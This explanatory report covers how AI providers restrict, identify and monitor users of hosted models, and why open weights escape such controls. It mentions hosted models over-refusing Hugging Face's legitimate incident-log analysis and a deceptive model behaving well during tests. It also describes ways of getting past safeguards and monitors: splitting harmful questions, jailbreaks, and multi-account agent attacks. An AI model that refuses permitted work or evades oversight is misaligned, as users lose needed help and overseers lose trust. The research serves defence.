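# Cutting off users and uses of general-purpose AI after release, and why open weights put it out of reach

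## What access restrictions are and what they depend on

General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants, can do many different tasks, and other companies can build them into their products. The company that develops such a model and offers it to others is its provider. Providers of the strongest models mostly keep them on servers they control and offer access through an app, a website or an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model. An access restriction is any limit the provider places on who may use a model served this way, how much, or for what. For example, the provider might suspend one account, cap the number of requests per minute, refuse help with one kind of task, or take the whole model offline.

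Access restrictions work only while the provider alone has the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and a big enough computer can run the model without asking anyone. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight models. They are often called "open-source" too, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "open-weight" for most of them because their developers release neither the training code nor the training data.

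### One request, there and back

Suppose a company runs a homework app on OpenAI's models. When a pupil types in a question, the app sends it to OpenAI's server in a request. In the sample request in OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, the header contains the API key, a secret string that identifies the customer, in this case the company. The body contains the model's name, the user's message, a maximum length for the answer and an end-user identifier. This identifier is a stable code that the customer attaches for each user, so OpenAI can recognize a returning pupil without knowing the pupil's name.

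A provider can refuse a request before the model processes any of it. *Claude API errors*, Anthropic's reference page for developers, lists the error codes for most of these early refusals. Cloudflare, a network company, blocks ordinary message requests larger than 128 megabytes before they reach Anthropic's servers. Code 401 means that the API key is malformed, expired or revoked, 402 means that there is a problem with the customer's billing, 403 means that the key lacks permission for the thing requested, and 429 means that the customer's organisation has hit its rate limit or monthly spending cap. These checks concern the account and the volume of traffic, and they work the same whatever the request is about.

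Access can also depend on content. Several of Anthropic's current models run behind classifiers, smaller models that score requests or answers for signs of prohibited use. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a classifier can stop a request before the model has produced anything, or break off an answer partway, in which case the customer should discard the fragment. The customer's software receives a normal response rather than an error, with a marker for a refusal and, usually, a category such as cyber harm or biological harm. If the customer has arranged for another model to take over refused requests, Anthropic may pass the request to a less capable model or leave it unanswered, depending on the category.

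The provider can also delay an answer to check it before the user sees it. Chatbots usually stream their answers, showing the words as the model produces them. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes how the company delays the stream for a user who may be breaking its rules, runs additional checks, and sends the answer only if it passes.

Once the model has answered, the provider's last opportunity to intervene is the user's next request. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of the controls that four large commercial providers run, reports that every response from Anthropic's API carries an ID and that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default. If the record shows misuse, the provider can refuse further requests by revoking the user's API key or blocking their identifier.

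### The same model on one's own machine

Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model runs it with a program that loads the weights into memory, processes the prompt and displays the answer. This requires no API key, nobody counts the requests, and a classifier runs only if the user installs one. The developer sees neither the prompt nor the machine. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) notes that a provider can authenticate API users, limit their rate and block them at any time, while models that people run locally are hard or impossible to monitor.

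Hardware still limits who can run open-weight models. At early-2025 prices, Solaiman and colleagues estimated that Llama 3.1 405B, then one of the best of these models, needed at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, or about $200,000 before the cost of servers. Most individuals can't afford that, but a state easily can. A small model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 (trained on its outputs) could run on a personal computer. Many users rent cloud machines instead of buying their own, and the cloud company can cut them off, though the developer cannot.

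The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes levels of access that range from a single application, to an API, to an API that also lets customers fine-tune the model (train it further for their own purposes), to weights that anyone can download. At the first three levels, the provider can still cut off access. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot close it again afterward.

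In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recounts that the company's response team used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded attacker events. The team first tried leading models behind commercial APIs, but these refused the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and exploit code. Hugging Face attributed the refusals to safeguards that mistook the material for an attack. The team completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, which it ran on its own machines, and no incident data left the company. The hosted models' safeguards had blocked the victim of the break-in, which got around them by using a model without such controls. An attacker with the same weights would also have been free of those controls. Hugging Face still recommended keeping provider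 safeguards, with a vetted self-hosted model in reserve for work that hosted models reject.

### Structured access

Keeping a model behind an interface as a deliberate safety measure is called structured access, and the idea is a few years old. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) responded to a debate about "publication norms", in which AI researchers asked which models and code they should publish and which they should withhold. Shevlane thought this question was too narrow because a model is both information, in the form of a file that people can inspect, copy and pass on, and a tool that does useful work. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the file, and can allow some uses while blocking others.

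Withholding part of the information about a model does not block its harmful uses while allowing the good ones. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its researchers worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the final piece of code needed to generate text. Users could not generate text with what was published, but anyone who found substitute code online had a fully working chatbot. Shevlane argued that, for a technology with both good and bad uses, no amount of information lets people do only the good things. Shared information also spreads from one recipient to the next, and the person who shared it cannot take it back if harm turns up later.

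Structured access therefore needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from escaping the use controls by altering the system or building their own copy. Developers can try to enforce both on software that runs on the user's device, with licence keys or encrypted weights, but Shevlane called that an uphill struggle and thought structured access was best suited to cloud services. The early example was OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved users reached through a web page or an API. OpenAI restricted access partly for commercial reasons and partly because it feared that an open release would help people mass-produce disinformation.

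One objection to access restrictions is that they give developers a great deal of power. Shevlane replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access, and that open release does not really distribute power over the technology, because people who can freely use a model still have no say in how others use it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) has since taken the first idea further, proposing that regulators run the tiers instead of developers. The second reply is a good one if the aim is collective rule-making. It does less for people like the Hugging Face engineers, who needed a model that would read their logs and had no interest in governing how others used models.

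### Before release and after it

A developer takes ex ante safety measures before a model goes into use, such as testing it for dangerous abilities or training it to refuse certain requests. Ex post measures come afterwards, in response to what the developer sees. The same mechanism can serve as both, as when a provider installs a filter at launch and tightens it after an incident.

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) argues that measures after release are needed because testing beforehand will not catch every problem. Testing methods are young and the range of possible uses is enormous. Some failures appear only when a model interacts with other systems or is used by inventive criminals outside the laboratory, and some harms, such as the effects of job losses, build up slowly. A deceptive model might also recognise a test and behave well until it was over.

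The other reason, which would hold even if testers missed nothing, is that a model can become more capable after release although its weights stay the same. People connect it to tools, find better ways of prompting it, or wrap it in software that lets it plan and act over many steps. O'Brien and colleagues give an invented example in which a company raises the number of prompts its customers may send per hour. Autonomous agents become practical for the first time because they no longer reach the limit a few minutes into each hour, and new businesses form around them. Journalists then find that one group has used the agents in a campaign to destabilise a small country, and the company restores the old limit for everyone except a few safety-critical customers.

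In 2023 this was partly a forecast, but by 2026 Ansari treated it as normal and argued that rules based only on the computing power used in training miss much of what a model can do. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations of training in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10<sup>24</sup> in one that samples many answers or reasons at length, because the developer makes up the hundredfold difference with computing power during use. The figures show the direction of the effect and don't measure any particular model. The effect matters for the timing of safety work, because a test on release day covers only the tools and methods available then.

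### Five kinds of restriction

O'Brien and colleagues, then at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, drew on how cybersecurity teams respond to incidents and sorted what a provider can do after release into five categories. These ideas took shape in their paper and Shevlane's, but neither is a guide to what providers do today. The examples below include both old and current practices.

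User-based restrictions limit who can use a model. A provider can blocklist particular people or groups, or allowlist trusted ones so that they keep access when everyone else loses it. OpenAI, for example, can block a single end-user identifier. If a customer sends no identifiers, OpenAI may respond to suspicious cybersecurity activity by temporarily revoking the entire organisation's access to the models concerned.

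Frequency limits slow users down without cutting them off. The provider caps the number of prompts, calls to outside software, end users, or applications built on the model. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the company's limits are meant to prevent misuse and manage capacity. New customers may start below the standard limits, which Anthropic describes as part of how it prevents fraud and abuse. Customers can spend at most $500 a month on the lowest standard tier and $200,000 on the highest.

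Capability or feature restrictions change what the model will do for a user. The provider can reduce how much text the model takes into account at once, stop offering fine-tuning, or filter out dangerous answers such as working malware or the genome of a virus. It can also retrain the model to drop a dangerous ability. However, O'Brien and colleagues caution that the usual method, rewarding the model for answers people approve of, steers it away from an answer without deleting the knowledge.

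Use-case restrictions forbid using a model for certain purposes. OpenAI's early rules for GPT-3, as Shevlane reports them, allowed tasks like picking keywords out of a passage, banned spam, and required case-by-case review for others, such as writing social media posts. Such rules depend on the provider knowing something about its customers. The line between this category and the previous one is not very firm. O'Brien and colleagues put limits on a model's use of tools here, but limits on its autonomy under capabilities.

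Shutdown removes the model for everyone, temporarily or permanently. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta withdrew Galactica, which made things up, after three days. Both were easy to withdraw because hardly anyone had built on them. O'Brien and colleagues worried that companies would hesitate to shut down a model once thousands of products depended on it, which is much of the reason for the four milder categories. A provider can combine categories, for instance by letting outside auditors fine-tune a model while ordinary customers cannot.

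Most of this has since become ordinary commercial practice. Ansari examined seven ways of enforcing limits on a hosted model, including access control, rate limits, output filters and an off-switch, and found that large providers already use the technology for all seven. Ansari adds that the controls are adequate for users of low or moderate skill and companies that cooperate, but that none is adequate against a state that runs the model itself.

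O'Brien and colleagues limited their scheme to models that people reach through an interface whose access the developer, or another company upstream, controls. They called the restrictions "largely unenforceable" for open-source models such as BLOOM and Llama 2. A developer can also lose control without publishing the weights. A thief who copies them has the same freedom as someone who downloaded them legally, and a business partner with its own copy can keep running a model after the developer has shut it down. O'Brien and colleagues therefore made control over access the prerequisite for all their other recommendations, and advised developers to require any partner that holds the weights to carry out a restriction when the developer orders one.

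## Preparing to cut off access before it is needed

A provider can block a particular user or use only if it can tell it apart from the rest. If it knows only which company sent a request, it has to cut off the whole company or do nothing, and neither works well when one user among thousands is causing the problem. Most of the preparation therefore goes into identifying who is behind each request. The rest consists of writing contracts, planning for customers who depend on the model, and deciding who may cut off access and when.

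### Levels of identity

A company that builds on OpenAI's models signs up as an organisation. Within it, the company can set up projects, such as one for each product, and each project can have its own API keys. The end user is the person who types into the company's product and may never have dealt with OpenAI. Anthropic's accounts have similar layers, with "workspaces" in place of projects.

The organisation is the easiest level to identify because it pays the provider, but blocking it also stops all its harmless uses of the AI. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the users of an organisation's products are harder to identify, and that a provider may need its customers to check those users' identities and share some of the data.

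Blocking a single key is narrower, but a thief's requests look just like the customer's. OpenAI tells customers to revoke and replace a key promptly if they think it has leaked. If a company runs all its products on one key, revoking it will interrupt them all. Giving each product its own project and key takes a little administration and is probably the easiest way to prepare. OpenAI requires a similar separation for its special cybersecurity access, which the organisation's owner has to switch on for a named project other than the default one.

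### The end-user identifier

Customers let OpenAI distinguish their end users by filling in a field called `safety_identifier`, which replaced an older field named `user`, according to OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier*. The customer chooses the value, and OpenAI asks it to hash the email address or username it usually already has for each person before sending it. A hash function turns any text into a string that looks random, and the same text always gives the same string, so each person keeps the same code while their address stays hidden. However, anyone who already has a list of addresses can hash each one and look for a match, unless the customer mixes in a secret of its own.

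The customer then sends the code with every request. The code does not carry over between OpenAI's interfaces, so a customer that offers both text chat and live voice has to send the same value to each. For people who try a product without logging in, the customer can send a session ID instead, though it may identify only a single visit.

Once OpenAI has blocked a code, the customer has to keep the person out, because someone who signs up again with another address gets a new code and looks like a new user to OpenAI. OpenAI suggests that customers make people register and log in, perhaps through an existing Gmail, LinkedIn or Facebook account, and adds that asking for a credit card or ID card reduces the risk further. Each step also puts off some honest users, and some checks don't suit every app. It is hard, for example, for a homework app to ask 12-year-olds for a credit card.

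OpenAI recommends that developers send an identifier for each user but does not require it. There is a decent case for leaving identifiers optional, since some products have no individual users (such as a program that sorts invoices overnight) and small developers already have a lot to set up. But the developers who care least about misuse are the least likely to send them.

Suppose a study app for biology students has 10,000 users, and 9,999 of them send five requests a day. The other wants help with a dangerous pathogen and sends 50 a day, of which OpenAI's classifiers flag 40. Without an identifier for each user, OpenAI sees one company sending about 50,000 requests a day, with fewer than one in a thousand flagged. If the flagged requests repeatedly cross its thresholds, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning, and the company has to find the abuser in its own logs. If the requests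 continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI stops the company's access to the model, and the other 9,999 students lose their study app.

With identifiers, OpenAI can see that 80% of one user's requests are flagged and block only that user's identifier, without disrupting the other students. Identifiers also make the flags easier to interpret, because 40 flagged requests from one person mean something different from 40 students each wording a question badly. If the classifiers were wrong and the user was simply very interested in virology, the mistake hurts one person instead of 10,000.

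An abuser who keeps opening new accounts can still get the app cut off, because the violations all come from the same organisation, and OpenAI warns that repeated violations can end the whole organisation's access. Users also lose some privacy, since OpenAI can now link all of one person's requests, even without a name. Users of a counselling app might mind this more than users of a study app.

### Checking who people are

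Identity verification requires users to give their names, so providers mostly reserve it for higher-stakes cases. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes separate checks for businesses and for people. A business gives its legal name and address and, if asked, a registration number and official documents, which OpenAI may compare with public records. A person shows a physical government ID and may have to take a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, which makes it harder for someone who has been cut off to return under a new one.

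Verifying the company behind an app reveals nothing about the people who use it. When OpenAI introduced this check in 2025, the analyst Avivah Litan noted in IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025) that it verified organisations, not individual users. The company behind the biology app could pass every check and still have the one user who abuses it. But verification does give the provider a real customer to warn, one with something to lose by ignoring the warning.

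Identity checks intrude on privacy, since a passport and a photograph of one's face are among the most sensitive things a company can ask for. Anthropic has tried to limit the number of copies. According to its *Identity verification on Claude*, an outside company, Persona, collects and holds the images. Anthropic can look at the records when needed, such as to review an appeal, but does not store the images itself or train models on them. Users therefore have to trust Persona as well as Anthropic.

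Some people cannot pass the identity checks because neither company accepts digital IDs, photocopies or student cards, and OpenAI takes documents only from the countries on its list. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* states that the company makes no exceptions, and its staff can neither override a failed check nor explain it. This makes it harder for a fraudster to persuade a support agent to grant access, but it also means staff cannot make an exception for an honest person with a damaged passport. OpenAI does let people who fail keep the access they already had.

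### Allowlists for risky work

Verification is most useful when it unlocks something, as in OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber (now called Daybreak), which gives security professionals models that refuse less of their work. Its lower tier is Daybreak Blue. Daybreak Red needs a separate approval, and GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI rates as "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own risk framework, needs another. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a Blue approval holds only for a particular person or service, organisation, project, model and product. The programme's legal addendum lists the approved credentials as the organisation's ID, its API keys and specific end-user IDs, and OpenAI forbids customers to share them with anyone outside.

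An allowlist doesn't keep attackers out if they can break into the accounts on it. O'Brien and colleagues describe an invented company whose model is under attack. It considers keeping the model running for trusted customers, but shuts it down for everyone because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts. This is a good argument for OpenAI's rule that individual members must have a hardware security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. However, the rule is a nuisance for people who lose their keys. They must wait 48 hours after entering a recovery key, and may lose the account for good if they lose every sign-in method and recovery key. The programme also excludes under-18s and isn't available in every region.

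Anthropic runs a similar scheme for its Claude models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers:

| Tier | Work it covers | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, building attack tools | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
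| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

An organisation that exceeds its seat limit on Anthropic's API loses the special access in every workspace until it is back within the limit. In the API console, Defense Access currently works only with keys that expire within seven days, and from December 15, 2026 it will not work with API keys at all. A stolen short-lived credential soon stops working, even if nobody notices the theft.

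Reviews like these favour established organisations. For Red Team Access, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent report, contract or client reference, so a talented new firm has to wait. An October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also lists reasons for refusal that have little to do with skill. Anthropic considers an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access, and takes more care with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. These concerns are sensible, but they can exclude a good defender because of the country it is in.

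When commercial models refused to read its attack logs, Hugging Face ran into the problem these programmes address. Incident response now falls under Defense Access. A two-day review is quick, but it is still a long wait during a break-in, so a company that might need the access should apply beforehand.

### Customers at one remove

Many customers reach a provider's models only through an intermediary. Some use a gateway, a service that forwards requests to many providers' models through one interface, and others buy access through a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft's Azure. This is convenient for the customer, but the provider may not be able to tell who the end user is.

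Gateways can pass identifiers to model providers. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains how customers set one code, which the gateway forwards to OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta in the field each uses. This also works when Azure or Bedrock serves OpenAI's models. If a model fails and the gateway switches to another, the code goes with the request. But for embeddings, which turn text into numbers for uses such as search, the gateway sends an identifier only to OpenAI's models.

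Cloud platforms are harder because the provider may not control the review process. Anthropic's cyber programme requires human review of automated safety flags by default, and in October 2026 the company said that Bedrock did not yet support this. It therefore limited the programme there to customers with an exemption from its data rules. To match cloud customers with the people it has verified, Anthropic has them open an Anthropic account, link their cloud account to it, and run a command to prove that they administer the cloud account. OpenAI also offers Daybreak through Bedrock, but approves each customer itself. These steps make the control more reliable, but less convenient for customers who chose a cloud platform so they could deal with just one supplier.

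### Customers whose data is not retained

Some businesses, such as hospitals and law firms, have good reasons not to want a provider to keep their requests. Providers offer them zero data retention, which means storing neither their requests nor the model's answers. This removes the record a human reviewer would want to consult before cutting anyone off.

For customers with zero data retention, OpenAI compensates with stricter real-time checks. It may block individual suspicious cybersecurity requests, sometimes partway through an answer, as well as limit a user or organisation that crosses its thresholds. End-user identifiers also work for these customers. Anthropic instead requires data retention for its cyber programme, except from organisations already exempt for certain models. It plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control.

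Automatic blocking protects privacy, but a classifier that judges one request at a time has less context, so it will probably interrupt more legitimate work. Mandatory retention gives reviewers records to examine, but security teams have to leave records of their own weaknesses with someone else. Storing the records under the customer's control might be the best compromise, if the provider can still see enough to investigate.

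### The right to suspend

A provider needs a contract that lets it cut off paying customers. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow the company to suspend all or part of a customer's access if it reasonably believes that the customer "or any User" is breaking its rules. One student's misuse could be enough for Anthropic to suspend an entire study app. Anthropic promises reasonable efforts to give written notice and to restore service once the customer has fixed the problem, but it accepts no liability for losses in the meantime. The customer is responsible for all activity under its account and must cooperate with reasonable requests to verify its identity and how it uses the models.

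The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement allows a gentler first step, in which OpenAI may ask the customer to suspend the offending end user. If the customer doesn't act promptly, OpenAI suspends the user itself. It can also suspend the customer, without notice if necessary, but in a security emergency it promises to make reasonable efforts to keep the suspension narrow. Asking the customer first makes sense because the customer knows its users and can hear their side, but it takes time, and a dishonest customer can stall. In the Trusted Access addendum, which covers the riskiest access, OpenAI reserves the right to suspend or end a customer's access at its sole discretion, without a refund.

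If a provider's rules are unclear, so is its right to suspend people for breaking them. In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) found large differences between the terms that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI had published by November 2025. For example, only Anthropic and OpenAI specifically prohibited developing weapons, and some of the other providers' rules were short and vague. Vague rules let a provider act against misuse that nobody foresaw, but they leave legitimate users unsure what is allowed. Specific rules can also cause problems. Anthropic's ban on systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, could cover ordinary social science. OpenAI required its own approval for national security uses, but the researchers found no direct way to request it. Davidson and colleagues propose a standard research addendum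 that would explicitly allow genuine studies with ethical oversight. This would help university researchers more than independent researchers, who often have no ethics board to approve their work.

### Fallbacks, triggers and decision-makers

The contract should also cover what happens to customers who cannot do without the model. O'Brien and colleagues want providers to work out fallbacks with their safety-critical customers and write them into the terms. Such a customer might return to an older model, switch to conventional software or human operators, or stay on an allowlist while others lose access. A provider will find it easier to cut off a model if it knows that the hospitals using the model can cope without it. But somebody has to maintain the backup and keep people in practice, possibly for years without needing it. O'Brien and colleagues also warn that in some areas, such as the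 decision to launch a nuclear weapon, relying on a model with a fallback is riskier than never relying on it.

The provider also has to decide in advance what will trigger a restriction. In O'Brien and colleagues' example about biological weapons, the trigger is evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, or a harmless one with the same abilities. The company then calls an emergency meeting and decides to keep the model running only for safety-critical customers, moving everyone else back to the previous generation until it has fixed the problem. Including the harmless design lets the company act before anyone has made anything dangerous. Agreeing on the trigger early also means nobody has to argue about where the line is while customers are complaining and revenue is falling. But nobody can list every danger beforehand, so staff also need a way to act when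 no trigger has been met.

Some decisions have to be automatic. A filter that catches instructions for making a pathogen must block them at once, because the harm may be done as soon as the user has read them. Slower or less clear cases should go to people, and O'Brien and colleagues recommend a written plan that names those people, says what each may decide, and covers what happens if senior staff are unreachable. Staff should practise the plan. Automatic triggers are fast and hard to influence by lobbying, but they repeat mistakes just as fast. People can avoid cutting off a customer who has done nothing wrong, but only if someone is available to review the case.

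A company can also give many people the power to stop things. On Toyota's production line, any worker can pull a cord that halts production, and Amazon's support agents can withdraw a product after reports of defects. This makes both necessary and needless stops more likely. Drug trials make stopping easier than restarting. During the COVID-19 vaccine trials, either the company or an independent safety board could pause a trial after a participant fell ill, but AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one of its trials. O'Brien and colleagues concede that such a process can be cumbersome. Each day of delay would hurt an AI provider with thousands of business customers, so it has reason to settle the conditions for restarting when it sets the triggers for stopping.

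A plan to cut off access helps only if the company follows it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest building restrictions into software where possible and backing the rest with public commitments or penalties. Governments could also require such plans, as US regulators already do for health care and financial firms.

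## Detecting misuse and finding out who is behind it

To carry out such a plan, people need evidence that someone is misusing the model and need to know which account to act on. The evidence often begins with a classifier that gives one request a high score. The provider can then check what else the account has done, look for other accounts that behave the same way, and pass the most worrying cases to human investigators, who can sometimes identify the person or group behind them. At each stage the provider learns more about fewer people, which limits its scrutiny of users who have done nothing wrong, who are most of the people it starts with.

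### Scoring single requests

A provider that scores requests has to choose the score at which it will block or investigate one. A low threshold catches more abuse but also interrupts more honest users. The choice is hard because many harmful requests don't look harmful. In January 2025 a man set off a bomb in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel, leaving one person dead and seven injured. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) recount in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* that he had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain rounds of ammunition, and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Hobby shooters ask the same things, so if a provider cut off everyone who did, almost all of them would be harmless.

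To measure the problem, Brown and colleagues generated biology questions that models with strong safeguards refused to answer, then had a weaker model break each one into innocuous-looking parts. Asked the 50 questions directly, GPT-5 refused nearly all of them and got about 1% right. When GPT-5 received only the parts and the weaker model assembled the answers, the score rose to about 51%. The questions were multiple-choice, so lucky guesses account for some of the 51%.

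The researchers then tested whether Llama Guard, a freely available classifier, could distinguish these parts from parts of questions that models normally answer. They measured this by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Llama Guard scored 0.60 on the split questions and 0.71 on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to drop its refusal. After training on samples of the attacks it would face, it scored 0.76 and 0.89. Providers rarely get such samples in advance, so their detectors would probably score below 0.76 on split questions.

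*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) also describes a more basic difficulty. Nobody can list every harmful aim in advance for a monitor to look for. A classifier trained on malware and weapons may miss a new kind of fraud.

### One account's history

If the provider can tell which requests come from the same user, it can judge them together. A classifier can handle fewer than about 100 requests at a time, so if it is given only the most recent ones, ordinary requests soon push out the suspicious ones. Brown and colleagues instead kept each user's 30 most suspicious requests, out of as many as 400, and had a classifier judge the whole set. If it judged the user harmful, the system refused that user's later requests.

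How much this helped depended on the classifier. The specially trained Llama Guard improved only from 0.76 to 0.79, while Llama-3-70B, a larger general-purpose model, went from 0.71 to 0.86, probably because the task requires working out how several unremarkable requests might fit together. But a user with a few harmful requests among many ordinary ones still caused far more false alarms with every classifier tested.

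The account's history also shows how a user reacts to refusals, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, list repeated attempts to get past them as a sign of misuse. Forty rewordings of a refused request are much stronger evidence than a single refusal. Zhang and colleagues want companies that build on models to keep their own detailed logs, since much can go wrong in the documents and tools they connect to the model. For example, a company that runs a homework app can see which pupil asked a question and what the app did with the answer, but the model's provider usually can't.

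Investigators can sometimes detect misuse without recognising its final aim. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* notes that an AI agent working through a task that has been split into parts typically does smaller harmful things, such as obtaining passwords, several steps before it finishes. Each of these is a reason to look at the account while there is still time to stop the task.

### Why most flags are wrong

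Even a good detector mostly flags innocent people if abusers are rare. In an invented example, a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 belong to abusers. Its detector flags 90% of the abusers and 0.5% of everyone else. Reviewers then check each flag and confirm 95% of the true ones and 2% of the false ones.

| | Abusers | Everyone else | Share who are abusers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
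| The detector flags | 900 | 4,995 | about 15% |
| Reviewers confirm | 855 | about 100 | about 90% |

A provider that suspended every flagged account would cut off more than five innocent customers for each abuser. Having reviewers check the flags first makes suspensions far more accurate, but at 20 minutes a case the checks take nearly 2,000 hours, about a year's work for one person. After review, 145 abusers still have access, because the detector missed 100 and the reviewers cleared the other 45.

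The result depends heavily on how rare the abuse is. If only 100 of the accounts belonged to abusers, the same detector and reviewers would catch about 86 of them and mistake about 100 innocent customers for abusers, so more than half of the people caught would be innocent. The most dangerous misuse, such as work on pathogens, is presumably among the rarest, so a provider looking for it needs either a much better detector or a gentler response to each flag.

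The 2% may also be too hopeful, because reviewers can make the same mistakes as the classifier. A hurried reviewer might have misclassified Hugging Face's logs as an attack, as the safeguards did. Reviewers do better when they can see who the customer is and what else the account has been used for.

Review also means strangers read people's conversations, so providers limit it. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, which covers business customers of its strongest models, says that no employee can read stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example when an automated system has flagged something, and a log they cannot alter records every access.

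### Links between accounts

Some misuse becomes visible only when the provider compares accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst, deliver insights based on real data and show its full reasoning. Many office workers might send something similar, but an innocent explanation is unlikely when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. In the cases Anthropic described, rival AI companies were collecting Claude's answers to train their own models.

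The accounts in one campaign also shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Anthropic compared IP addresses (which show where on the internet a request came from), other data attached to the requests, and the servers involved. No single clue would be enough, since colleagues may share a company card and a whole university may share a few IP addresses, but several together are much harder to explain innocently.

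Careful abusers may share no card or address, and then the provider has to rely on what the accounts ask for. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor for this. Several of them had worked on the 2025 benchmark. The monitor handles each request in four steps:

1. An ordinary classifier gives the request a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
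2. Another model turns the request and its context into a long list of numbers, an embedding, such that texts about similar things get similar lists.
3. The monitor compares this list with the average of each existing group of requests and adds the request to the closest group, or starts a new group if none is close enough.
4. If the request scores high enough by itself, or if the highest scores in its group add up to more than a set threshold, a language model examines the suspicious requests together and decides whether to refuse the new one.

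Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a provider examines any single request that scores at least 0.9 and any group whose five highest scores add up to at least 2.5. If five accounts each send one request scoring 0.55, the provider wouldn't examine any of them separately, but it would examine them as a group because their scores add up to 2.75. The monitor is fast because it compares each request with a limited number of group averages instead of every past conversation. In the researchers' tests, the extra delay was negligible for about 99% of requests.

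Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on hard cybersecurity challenges that an AI system had split among agents in separate accounts. The model directing the attack could not solve any of the challenges alone, but it solved 37% to 40% of them by coordinating stronger agents that each saw only part of the task. An ordinary monitor caught nearly all attacks that split a task within one conversation, but only 20% of those that split it across several accounts.

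With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 81% to 87% of the attacks and refused something in 2.4% to 3.1% of the harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor caught 75% with a similar rate of false alarms. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 66% and the ordinary one 55%, with false alarms in about 1.5% of harmless conversations.

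Comparing accounts helps, but the researchers found that the advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows, and a real provider would probably have far more than a hundred harmless conversations for each attack. A false-alarm rate of 1.5% would also interrupt 15,000 conversations in every million. That might be tolerable for refusing a request or starting an investigation, but it's far too high for closing accounts automatically.

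Six people then spent two months trying to beat the monitor, using more than 1,100 user IDs. It was also good at catching ordinary jailbreaks, because people reuse variants of the same prompt when they change accounts. The exercise also showed that ambiguous requests could stay in a group's memory too long and set off false alarms, so the researchers changed how the monitor selects evidence. Some unfairness is built into the approach, though, since a user may be refused partly because of what strangers have sent.

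Tests for coordination between accounts can also flag innocent people. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) tested monitors against real chat traffic and found that ordinary accounts were barely more coordinated than chance, which is why coordination is a useful signal. But research teams often run large sets of test questions to measure a model. When the researchers ran a harmless evaluation of this kind, one of their tests flagged it 97% of the time from ten accounts and 42% of the time from three. Another test caught 85% of real collusion at first, but less than a quarter once the colluding accounts imitated ordinary users, and none on weeks of traffic that the researchers had not used to develop it. A provider that relies on such tests would risk catching well-behaved researchers who work openly more reliably than people who are hiding.

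### From accounts to a group

Once a provider knows that fifty accounts belong together, it still has to find out whose they are, so investigators look for outside information that matches the accounts. Anthropic traced one of the campaigns against Claude to the Chinese AI company Moonshot because data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It checked the timing of another campaign against the published product plans of MiniMax, also a Chinese AI company. In some cases, other companies had seen the same people on their own platforms, and their tips helped confirm who they were.

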